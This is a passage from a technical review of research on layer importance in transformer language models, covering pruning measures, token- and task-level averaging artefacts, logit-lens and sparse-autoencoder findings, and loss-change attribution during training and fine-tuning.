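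Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect over all tokens and prompts instead of the mean, because a late layer might be essential only occasionally. Taking the maximum avoids diluting a rare effect, but one unusual token can determine the result. Most of these experiments also used only ten GSM8K problems.

The pattern is weaker in the Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model is an exception, since it uses all its layers and its early layers add less than its late ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the same approach to Qwen-2.5 models and again found underused depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks, though it reports that its measures are somewhat unstable. Late layers therefore seem to be underused in many models, but not in all of them.

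Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens, and found that this average did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in a question. Like BERT's centre of gravity, this average could stay constant if harder problems relied more on both early and late layers. But a separate test supports their conclusion that harder problems do not use deeper layers. When they erased the information at individual tokens, the erasure stopped mattering around the middle of Llama's layers, even for tokens involved in later steps of an arithmetic problem.

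### Small changes with large effects

Measuring the effect of removing layers directly is slow. Hinostroza and colleagues needed an average of 4.6 hours to prune a quarter of Llama-3-8B by removing layers and checking accuracy, compared with about 9 minutes using cosine scores. The faster method is only worthwhile if a low score reliably indicates that a layer can be removed without harm, and they prove that a low score does not guarantee this.

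A simplified version of their proof uses a network with three layers and a residual stream of three numbers. The network answers A if the first number is larger than the second, and B otherwise. It ignores the third number. The correct answer is A.

Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number. Layer 3 multiplies the first number by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third.

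| | Full network | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | skipped |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | A | B |

Layer 2 has a cosine score of only 0.00005 because the third number, 100, is so large that the layer barely turns the vector. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the score arbitrarily small. But layer 3 amplifies layer 2's small change, and without that change the network gives the wrong answer. Layer 1 has a score of 0.99, yet removing it leaves the answer at A. The cosine score is therefore misleading for both layers.

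Hinostroza and colleagues extend the construction to any set of distinct labelled examples, so that removing the layer with the lowest score drops accuracy from 100% to zero. They built this network by hand, so the proof doesn't show how often trained models behave this way. It does identify two conditions to look for: large changes in directions that don't affect the answer, and later layers that amplify small changes.

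To see whether this happens in practice, they removed layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested each model on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the resulting change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The correlations are negative, as expected, since higher scores should go with larger falls in accuracy. But the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in those changes, based on the squared correlations.

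The cosine score also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem because requiring an exact match is strict. A random order of each model's 28 ranked layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Many layers may also do nearly equal damage when removed, in which case their true order is uncertain. The score made substantial errors in 53.6% of cases, which is better evidence that it is unreliable.

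Some features of the comparison put the cosine score at a disadvantage. The 28 layers exclude the first two and last two, which are easy to identify as important, so the results only describe the middle of each network. The score averages over every token, whereas accuracy on several of the datasets depends only on the last token of each example. The correlations also pool ten tasks, and because a layer's cosine score hardly changes from task to task, it couldn't track differences between tasks even if it perfectly predicted the average damage from removing the layer.

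These points don't explain away the largest failures. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low cosine score, but removing it costs an average of 66% of accuracy over the ten datasets and reduces performance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, to guessing. The 66% is best read as a relative loss, because Hinostroza and colleagues define a layer's relevance as

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

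On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, a model that scored 70% would fall to about 40% if it lost 66% of its above-chance accuracy, a drop of about 30 percentage points. An average drop of 66 points would be implausible here, since even a perfect model would drop only 50 points on a two-option test if it were reduced to guessing.

CKA has the same problem as the cosine score. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) used CKA to choose one layer to delete from Qwen3-8B. The choice was layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Deleting layer 17, chosen by measuring how much the output changed when two layers were swapped, raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

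### Averages over tasks

An earlier study by He and colleagues mapped cosine scores on several datasets and concluded that the same layers were unimportant almost regardless of the task. Hinostroza and colleagues found a similar pattern in the cosine scores, but not in the damage from removal. Two layers show how large the differences can be:

| Layer removed | MathInstruct (maths) | CodeAlpaca (programming) | Mean of the two |
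|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, layer 14 | about 41% loss | about 1% loss | 21% loss |
| Mistral, layer 23 | about 25% gain | about 6% loss | 9.5% gain |

The mean for OLMo's layer 14 doesn't describe the effect on either task. The mean for Mistral's layer 23 is more misleading, because it makes removing the layer look like an improvement when removal harms programming. When importance is averaged over tasks, a layer that matters a little for everything can get the same score as one that matters a lot for a few tasks, and gains on one task can cancel losses on another.

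Choosing layers with a poor measure can also make a task look more dependent on depth than it is. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment of Gromov and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, but chose which layers to remove by their effect on accuracy on each task's training set. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and GSM8K accuracy hardly fell after they removed two. Reasoning tasks therefore seemed to need every layer partly because the wrong ones had been removed. But two layers out of 32 isn't many, so maths still appears more sensitive to pruning than general knowledge.

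A task average can still be a good way to choose which layers to delete from a general-purpose model. The next table gives Llama-3-8B's mean accuracy on eight benchmarks after Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the model without healing.

| Basis for choosing layers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No removal | 70.0% |
| Accuracy on each task separately | 67.5% |
| Accuracy on a mix of all eight tasks | 65.0% |
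| Accuracy on ARC-Easy alone | 63.2% |
| Cosine score on the same mix | 60.1% |
| Accuracy on web text (C4) alone | 50.2% |

The second row comes from eight pruned models, one for each task. A single model chosen from the mix scores only 2.5 points lower on average, though it scores 5 points lower on MMLU. The last row shows why it matters which data is used to measure damage: layers that matter little for predicting web text can matter a great deal for answering questions. The cosine score did better, and its results stayed near 60% whichever data Hinostroza and colleagues used. It is a reasonable fallback when the pruned model's tasks are unknown.

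### Likelihood and free generation

The result can change with the scoring method even when the task stays the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU with three scoring methods. Two use likelihood, comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In the third, the model writes its answer freely.

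Only the earliest layers appeared vital under likelihood scoring, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses when the models generated answers freely. The questions and models were the same, so a claim that deep layers don't matter for MMLU is incomplete unless it states the scoring method.

Song and colleagues take this as evidence that deep layers support reasoning and coherence over long answers. Another possibility is that long answers simply have more places to go wrong. If removing a layer makes 1% of tokens wrong, a one-token answer is still right 99% of the time, but a 100-token answer in which every token has to be right is still right only 37% of the time. Deep layers could then look important for generation without doing anything specific to reasoning.

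Gromov and colleagues have some evidence against this alternative. As they removed layers from Llama-2-70B, its accuracy on MMLU questions stayed fairly flat even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. But that model was much larger, and healing may have repaired the errors that would otherwise accumulate. Testing the same model with short and long written answers, without healing, would help separate the explanations.

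Likelihood scores differ in what they measure. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which layers to remove from three 8-billion-parameter models. One minimised perplexity on web text, and the other preserved the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. The first mostly selected neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network, while the second selected layers that were more spread out.

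In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the seven layers that scored as least important for perplexity raised the average perplexity on three collections of ordinary text from 10.3 to 21.0. Removing the seven that scored as least important for the commonsense questions raised it to 166. Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the objective and the data as well as the model. They chose the layers using one random seed and 64 examples, so the exact selections may be unstable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

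*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* found a smaller conflict of the same kind. It compared two rules for choosing four layers to remove. The rule that gave better perplexity gave lower average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks, 65.1% compared with 68.2%.

### Heads inside an important layer

A layer's score also combines the effects of its parts. Song and colleagues found that removing any of several layers of Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, greatly reduced accuracy on GSM8K with free generation, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. They then removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 60 points for each of a few heads, and by little or nothing for most.

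If removing any one of four heads lowered accuracy by 60 points and removing any of the other 28 had no effect, the mean drop per head would be 7.5 points, which matches none of them. Removing a layer takes out all 32 heads and the MLP together, so the resulting drop isn't this mean, and it can't be the sum of the separate drops because accuracy can't fall below zero. But a single score for layer 35 still hides how concentrated the effect is in a few heads, and someone who knew only that score might wrongly assume that the whole layer was essential.

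Song and colleagues call these reasoning heads, which may be an overstatement. Layer 35 is the last layer of the model, and Lad and colleagues found that final layers are often sensitive even on ordinary text. The heads could be necessary for writing any coherent answer. Removing them and testing the model on simple writing tasks would show whether their role is specific to reasoning.

Other layers don't have such dominant heads. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, the largest single-head losses on GSM8K were about 3 points at layer 12, 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30. Head-by-head tests are therefore most useful on layers that removal has already identified as important.

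### Other meanings of importance

Researchers sometimes call two layers redundant because one can take the other's place. Garcia tested this by copying one layer's weights over another's and, separately, by swapping the two layers. Copying removes one layer's computation, while swapping keeps both and changes only their order. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swapping test did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by the copying test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damage was about equal, so neither test is a dependable substitute for deleting the layer and measuring the result.

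A layer's importance can also mean how much fine-tuning changes it. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared this measure with the damage caused by removing layers. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters. Removal did the most damage near the input, while fine-tuning changed layers near the output most. Freezing the layers whose removal does the least damage would therefore tend to freeze the ones that fine-tuning changes most.

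The correlation was positive in the attention-free Mamba models and close to zero (0.05) in Zamba2-2.7B, which combines Mamba and attention layers. Its attention layers make up 17% of the network and receive 36% of the change from fine-tuning, but account for only 10% of the damage from removal. Abbes and colleagues conclude that the whole-model correlation averages a transformer-like part and a Mamba-like part, and that a value near zero doesn't mean the two kinds of importance are unrelated.

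## Layer profiles broken down by token and by input

Averaging over tokens can distort a layer profile, just as averaging over tasks can, because tokens in the same text differ in how easy they are to predict and which layers they depend on.

### Early layers, maths and blank spaces

One easy way to look for specialised layers is to disturb a model's early layers, then its late layers, and compare the damage on two kinds of text. If disturbing the early layers harms maths more, relative to the other text, than disturbing the late layers does, the early layers may seem to specialise in maths. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this reasoning on GSM8K solutions and on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

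They disturbed either the first third or the last third of the layers. At each of these layers, they replaced the residual stream h with

0.8h + 0.2g

where g is the average stream at the same layer and position over all the texts in the collection. They then checked how often the model's top prediction matched the token three places ahead, instead of the next token. Damage D is the resulting fall in accuracy, and their measure is a difference of differences:

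contrast = [D_early(maths) − D_early(Wikipedia)] − [D_late(maths) − D_late(Wikipedia)]

Suppose that disturbing the early layers lowers accuracy by 6 points on maths and 3 on Wikipedia, and disturbing the late layers lowers it by 4 and 3. Maths loses 3 points more than Wikipedia in the early case and 1 point more in the late case, so the contrast is 3 − 1 = 2 points, which would suggest that maths relies more on early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B the measured contrast was +0.0253, or about 2.5 points, and it was positive in all five models that Li and colleagues checked.

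They then computed the contrast separately for each type of target token, meaning the token the model has to predict. They did this for three of the models:

| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, pooled | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
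| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, in Wikitext's proportions | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

Only whitespace has a positive contrast. Without it, the overall contrast becomes negative in all three models, and the same experiment would suggest that maths relies more on late layers.

The whitespace result comes from what a disturbed model predicts by default. GSM8K solutions end with phrases such as "The answer is 9", and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, makes the space before the number a separate token. A single space is the most common target in GSM8K. When Li and colleagues disturbed the late layers, a space became Qwen's top prediction at about 70% of GSM8K positions, almost regardless of the correct token. Whitespace accuracy on GSM8K therefore rose from about 2%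 to between 79% and 95% in the three models. On Wikitext, the default was more often a comma or "and", and whitespace accuracy changed by at most 16 points.

The "damage" from disturbing the late layers is thus large and negative on whitespace in maths, and subtracting it makes the contrast positive. In Qwen, the late layers contribute +0.619 to the whitespace contrast and the early layers −0.101. The apparent evidence for early layers therefore comes from the late layers.

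How much this affects the pooled figure depends on how common whitespace is. For Qwen, it makes up 8.1% of targets in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext. If both collections had the same whitespace share w, and the mix of other tokens stayed roughly constant, Qwen's contrast would be about

0.518w − 0.025(1 − w)

This is zero when w is about 4.6%. GSM8K is above that level and Wikitext is below it, so the sign depends on which collection's proportions a researcher uses. The same calculation gives a break-even share of 3.9% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma. Wikitext's whitespace share is 2.8% with Llama's tokenizer and 2.7% with Gemma's, so applying Wikitext's proportions to both collections reverses the sign in Llama but not in Gemma.

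The difference between the two collections matters less than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's contrast is still +0.0207 when both collections are given GSM8K's proportions. The mismatch in proportions adds only +0.0057, and it slightly lowers the contrast in the other two models. Most of the artefact comes from giving substantial weight to a type of token that the disturbed model gets right by accident.

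The pattern appears in more than one pair of collections. Li and colleagues rated how risky each comparison was with a screening rule that uses only the tokenizer's output, such as the gap in whitespace share. Among comparisons rated medium or high risk, all 14 combinations of model and text pair with a positive pooled contrast turned negative without whitespace. Only 2 of the other 10 positive results did. The whitespace effect also persisted at least 17 tokens away from the final answer phrase, so that phrase alone can't explain it.

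A subtler version of the problem appeared in ordinary next-token prediction, with a disturbance that mixed in activations from another text. Content words now had a positive contrast, between 0.009 and 0.015 in five models. But the undisturbed models correctly predicted a larger share of the content words in GSM8K than in Wikitext, so they had more correct predictions to lose in GSM8K. When Li and colleagues separated the words each model had predicted correctly from those it had missed, and weighted the two groups equally across collections, the contrast fell to between −0.003 and +0.003.

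They propose a reporting rule for any claim that some layers specialise in a task. Researchers should report the proportion of each type of target token and the effect for each type, and check that the overall effect keeps its sign when both collections have the same proportions. If one type still shows a positive effect, they should split it by whether the undisturbed model predicts the token correctly. The rule requires little extra computation, since it mostly reuses predictions the experiment has already produced.

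The main analysis covers three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, 300 texts per collection and one mild disturbance. Predicting three tokens ahead is also an unusual test. The study shows convincingly how this artefact arises, but it doesn't rule out a special role for early layers in maths. Many GSM8K results from layer removal are counts of correct final answers, which extra spaces can't inflate. But perplexity is averaged over every token, so comparing it across different kinds of text could have a similar problem.

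### Correlations within and between languages

Pooling can also distort the relationship between a layer statistic and the outcome a researcher wants to predict. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, studied this using 9,000 natural language inference examples in 15 African languages. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ogunade asked whether layer statistics could identify the examples on which a larger model would assign a higher probability to the right answer than a smaller model would.

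Angular dispersion measures how widely an example's token vectors point in different directions. At layer 8 of mDeBERTa, a 12-layer model, its correlation with the benefit of the larger model was +0.296 over all examples, but only +0.061 when Ogunade computed it within each of the 15 languages and combined the results. Effective rank at layer 12 had a correlation of −0.009 over all examples and −0.127 within languages. Choosing a statistic by its correlation over all examples would therefore have favored angular dispersion, even though effective rank had the stronger correlation within languages.

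A formula in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) explains how this happens. If a share a of one variable's variance and a share b of the other's lie between groups, then

pooled r = √(ab) · r_between + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) · r_within

where r_between is the correlation between the group averages. In one of its examples, about 75% of the variance of both variables lies between groups, the correlation within groups is +0.63 and the correlation between groups is −1.00. The pooled correlation is −0.60, another case of Simpson's paradox.

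Differences between languages account for 76% of the variance in angular dispersion and 13% of the variance in the larger model's benefit. The within-language correlation therefore contributes only about 0.03 to the pooled figure, so nearly all of the +0.296 must come from differences between languages. The formula works less well for effective rank, which has only 4% of its variance between languages. Those differences could move the pooled correlation only from about −0.12 to −0.05, not to −0.009. The remaining gap may arise because the formula applies to ordinary correlations, whereas Ogunade used rank correlations and controlled for text length and other variables.

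Pooling languages was therefore unsafe even when only a small share of the variance was between them. Ogunade had suspected that this share would generally predict the size of the error in pooled correlations, but the relationship was strong in one model (+0.917) and weak in the other two (+0.133 in each). In all three models, angular dispersion depended on language far more than effective rank did.

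The models are small, and the benefit was measured on only one pair of them. Even the within-language correlation of −0.127 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ranks. It weakened to −0.027 when Ogunade tested whether the larger model corrected a wrong answer, and no signal in the study made switching between the models more accurate than always using the larger one. The study is weak evidence that effective rank is useful, though it is good evidence that pooling can mislead.

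Some pooled correlations remain after controlling for layer position. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a statistic to predict how well steering works at a layer. After this control, the statistic still correlated with the effect of steering (+0.507 over 130 data points).

### How many layers a token needs

A layer profile averaged over tokens may also hide that some predictions form much earlier than others. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) followed predictions through four models with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, a determiner such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

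Gupta and colleagues found that early layers predict common tokens almost by default, so the early appearance of determiners doesn't necessarily mean that the model works them out faster. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top predictions, and later layers changed about 80% of those predictions. A layer that always predicts "the" will be right whenever "the" is the answer. Measuring the layer at which a prediction takes the top rank and keeps it excludes some of these accidental matches, and it gave the same ordering.

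Gupta and colleagues also looked at facts whose answers take three tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. By the third token, most of the answer is already in the input. They counted only correct predictions, so the averages cover different sets of facts, with 409 for the first token and 924 for the third. Averaging over the answer tokens would still combine quite different depths into a number near layer 20.

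In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the logit lens to six open models and found that predictions settle late in most of them. This is compatible with a token first reaching the top early, because it can then lose its place and return.

Token type alone doesn't determine the depth. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines models that run the same layers repeatedly and can stop at a different point for each token. On educational web text, numerals stopped after 3.81 rounds on average and words after 4.25, but on simple children's stories numerals took longer than words. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), which proposes the share of late-settling tokens as a measure of reasoning effort, gives an example in which the answer "13" surfaces at earlier layers once it has already appeared in the text.

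Tokenisation also affects how many layers a model takes to combine the pieces of a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measures this with activation patching. Patching the word's last position achieved 80% of the full effect by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. Tokenisers tend to split rare words into more pieces, so texts with many rare words could seem to need more early layers even if their meaning were no harder to process.

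Nishikawa and colleagues intervened on the network, as the patching study did, while the other studies read predictions or states as they pass through it. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, they suppressed the attention updates from a chosen layer onward at every position except the last, left the MLP updates in place, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed at individual positions. If suppressing attention from layer 12 onward doesn't change the prediction at a position, then from that layer on, the prediction doesn't depend on further information from other tokens.

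The table compares two positions in one prompt, "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is, and the margin is the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens. Each figure is the absolute change from the normal run. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Attention suppressed from | Entropy, "recognition" | Entropy, "symbolic" | Margin, "recognition" | Margin, "symbolic" |
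|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 2.45 | 2.01 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Layer 12 | 0.53 | 2.37 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Layer 17 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Layer 22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Measured by entropy, the prediction after "recognition" has largely settled at layer 12, while the prediction after "symbolic" has not, and the mean change of 1.45 describes neither. The margin gives the opposite order at the same layer, so it's unclear which prediction settles first. The two positions clearly respond differently, but any single settling depth assigned to either would depend on the measure.

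The method itself also causes part of the general decline down the table, because suppressing attention from a later layer onward removes fewer updates. Nishikawa and colleagues show detailed results for only two prompts and one small model. They set no threshold for when a prediction counts as settled, so they report no settling depth for any token. Their study is best treated as a demonstration of a method that keeps tokens separate.

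### Harder problems and deeper layers

If tokens differ in the depth they need, hard problems might use more layers than easy ones. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in Llama 3.1 70B, and *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found no systematic difference by difficulty either. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, point out that both studies averaged over many answer tokens. Most tokens in a written solution may be easy even when the problem is hard, so averaging could hide extra depth at the few difficult ones.

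Curth and colleagues used short stories about families, in which each sentence states one relationship and the model has to combine them. A two-step story says that Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so no averaging across answer tokens is needed. They measured difficulty by the number of relationships in the chain, from 2 to 10, with 100 stories at each length.

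With the logit lens, most smaller models showed little difference between easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers to easy stories began to appear several layers before correct answers to hard ones. Curth and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time to see where the information travelled. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final position earlier, but this result did not hold for stories with a wider range of relationships.

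The evidence was clearer after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, particularly in the larger models, and the models used more layers to combine information from different tokens. These models also lost their general ability to write text. When the researchers instead trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept this ability. Patching still showed more layers in use for harder stories, but the logit lens showed no such difference.

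Curth and colleagues describe the evidence from models without fine-tuning as limited, which seems right. The patching tests used about 30 stories per setting, and the largest models had 14 billion parameters. Their explanation for the earlier negative results is plausible but untested, because they changed the task, the definition of difficulty and some of the measurements along with the number of answer tokens. Scoring each token of the original maths solutions separately and comparing the hard steps with the routine ones would test this explanation more directly.

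### Features that move between layers

Averaging over tokens can also hide which layers individual features are active in. A sparse autoencoder normally learns its dictionary from one layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at layer 5 is the same as one at layer 10. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer, so all layers share one dictionary. Since the stream carries information forward, they expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

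Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was often active at just one layer for a single token. That layer differed from token to token, so the same feature looked active at many layers when they combined 10 million tokens. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. The variance of the feature's layer number is 0 for each token alone. If the feature is equally active on both tokens, combining them gives a mean of layer 6 and a variance of 9. A profile of the combined activity would suggest that the feature is spread over the network, although it is never active at two layers for the same token.

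Lawson and colleagues measured this by splitting the variance in layer number, much as Ogunade split variance between and within languages. Over all tokens, the average variance for one feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features together, so most features had no fixed layer. The variance for one feature on one token was about 1–10% of that feature's variance over all tokens, which means nearly all of the apparent spread came from combining tokens.

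Part of the single-layer pattern may come from the autoencoder. The standard version used by Lawson and colleagues allows only 32 active features for each vector, so a feature that drops from 32nd to 33rd place counts as switched off even if it has barely weakened. A feature's representation may also change direction between layers, so that it would appear as several features in a shared dictionary. To test this, they used the tuned lens to make the layers more alike before training. The share of variance within features fell to about 37–41%, and the spread for a single token grew, but the overall pattern remained.

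The study mostly used small Pythia models, and its largest model was Llama 3.2 3B. The autoencoders were imperfect, and replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.35 to 1.48 in the standard versions. Despite these limits, the study is the most extensive evidence here that a feature's location depends on the token, since it covers eight models and millions of tokens.

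## Changes in individual layers during training and fine-tuning

Researchers usually track a network's training by its average loss over a set of texts. This average tends to fall smoothly, but the network can get worse at a particular task in the meantime. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that Pythia-160M's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 after 1,000 training steps to 2.68 after 10,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy at choosing which of two names completes a sentence dropped below chance and then recovered.

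A loss curve doesn't show which layers produced the improvement. Measuring how far each layer's weights moved doesn't show this either, because weights can move a long way without affecting the loss.

### Dividing a change in loss among parameters

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, proposed Loss Change Allocation, which gives every parameter a share of each rise or fall in the loss. The total change in loss equals the gradient added up along the path that the weights take during training, and this sum separates into one term per parameter:

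L(end) − L(start) = Σ ∫ (∂L/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ

Here θᵢ is the i-th parameter. A term is negative if the parameter's movement lowered the loss and positive if it raised the loss. The terms have the same units as the loss, so researchers can add them up over a matrix, a layer or the whole network.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters, its loss is a² + b², and one training step moves (a, b) from (3, 1) to (1, 2). The change in a lowers the loss by 8 (1² − 3² = −8), and the change in b raises it by 3 (2² − 1² = 3). The loss curve shows only the net fall of 5, from 10 to 5.

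A quicker estimate multiplies each gradient at the start of the step by the distance moved. This gives changes of −12 and +2, a total fall of 10, twice the actual fall. Lan and colleagues therefore also use the gradients at the middle and end of each step. In one of their networks, the quicker estimate overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%, while the more careful one was off by less than 0.1%.

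The total change in loss doesn't depend on the path between the two sets of weights, but each layer's share of it can. For example, if the loss is a × b and both parameters go from 1 to 0, the loss falls by 1. If a moves first, the whole fall is attributed to a, and if they shrink together, half is attributed to each. Lan and colleagues use the path the optimiser took, so a layer's share describes one training run and is not a fixed property of the finished network.

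They applied the method to small image classifiers, in which each layer is a single convolutional or fully connected layer. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, only 50.7% of the parameters that affected the loss lowered it at an average step. Over all of training, the first and last layers raised the loss and every other layer lowered it, consistently across ten runs.

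Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved the final loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then contributed less to reducing it. If a layer's changes during training raise the loss overall, it is reasonable to try freezing that layer, though the other layers may depend on those changes.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere. They trained with momentum, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones, so the information behind an update was on average nine steps old. As they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, its contribution shifted from raising the loss to lowering it, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay. Neighbouring layers did worse, and some began to raise the loss. This is convincing evidence that timing matters, because they changed the delay directly. It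 also means that a layer's contribution depends on how the optimiser treats the other layers.

The effect isn't universal. No layer raised the loss overall in two small networks trained on handwritten digits, and in another image classifier the last layer raised it with one optimiser but not with another. Layers can also learn at the same times even when their total effects on the loss differ. In a three-layer digit classifier, peaks in learning about a particular digit lined up across all three layers an average of 9.4 times, compared with 0.4 times after random shifts of up to two steps.

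### Loss changes in transformers

Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, applied the method to transformers with 12 layers, which they trained from scratch for three purposes: filling in masked words, predicting the next word, and translating. (The translation model had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation.)

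The MLP parts accounted for most of the fall in loss in all three models, and they contributed most in the final layers. The attention parts had quite different profiles. In the masked-word model, attention contributed most in the last layers, somewhat less in the first two, and little in between. In the next-word model, it contributed most in layer 1 and layers 6–10, and less in the final layer. Adding the attention and MLP contributions would mostly show the MLP profile, making the difference between the training objectives much harder to see.

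Part of the MLPs' lead comes from their size. With the usual dimensions, each MLP matrix has four times as many parameters as each attention matrix. Vázquez and colleagues report a roughly tenfold difference, so size probably doesn't explain all of it.

Unlike Lan and colleagues, they found no layer, attention part or MLP part that raised the loss over training as a whole, though some did at individual steps. In the next-word model this stopped after about 1,100 steps, but in the masked-word model it continued almost to the end of training, mainly in the attention parts of layers 2–5. The two studies differ in task, architecture and network size, so it is unclear why only the image classifiers had layers that raised the loss overall.

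The profiles mostly stayed the same when Vázquez and colleagues changed the language, the type of text and the amount of data. The clearest exception was an Estonian masked-word model trained on less data, in which the first layers contributed more. This suggests that the training objective affects the profile more than the particular text does, at least in models of this size.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, took the idea in a different direction. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss by training example and by direction in weight space, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. For an example x and a direction b, the main term is

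(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

and a further term corrects for curvature. They choose directions in which the loss curves sharply at some point in training, then group examples whose losses change at similar times along the same direction.

POLCA can reveal sudden improvements that the average loss hides. If the loss on each of ten equally large groups of examples suddenly falls by 1 at a different time, the average loss falls by only 0.1 each time. A change in one layer shrinks in the same way when it is averaged over layers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, while POLCA also identified the examples that required carrying a digit.

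POLCA's directions can run through several layers, so the method doesn't use the layer as its basic unit. It also discards directions along which the average loss rises over training. This helps remove oscillations, but it makes POLCA unsuitable for finding the kind of harmful movement that Lan and colleagues reported.

### The depth profile of fine-tuning

Many fine-tuning methods freeze the early layers or give the late ones higher learning rates, on the assumption that late layers need to change more. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested how generally late layers do change more, using 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but the set also included Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent network.

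Billa ran 290 short texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged each text's token vectors. He compared the averages from before and after at seven relative depths: 0.10, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00. His main measure was Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. It is 0 if the sets are identical apart from rotation and scale, and at most about 1.41. He then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output.

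The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs. These runs cover 38 combinations of model and training objective, each under five training set-ups, so they are not 190 independent tests. Two of the set-ups favour late layers by design, one with lower learning rates for early layers and one that freezes the bottom half of the network. But the slope was positive in every run that used the same learning rate for all layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on those choices.

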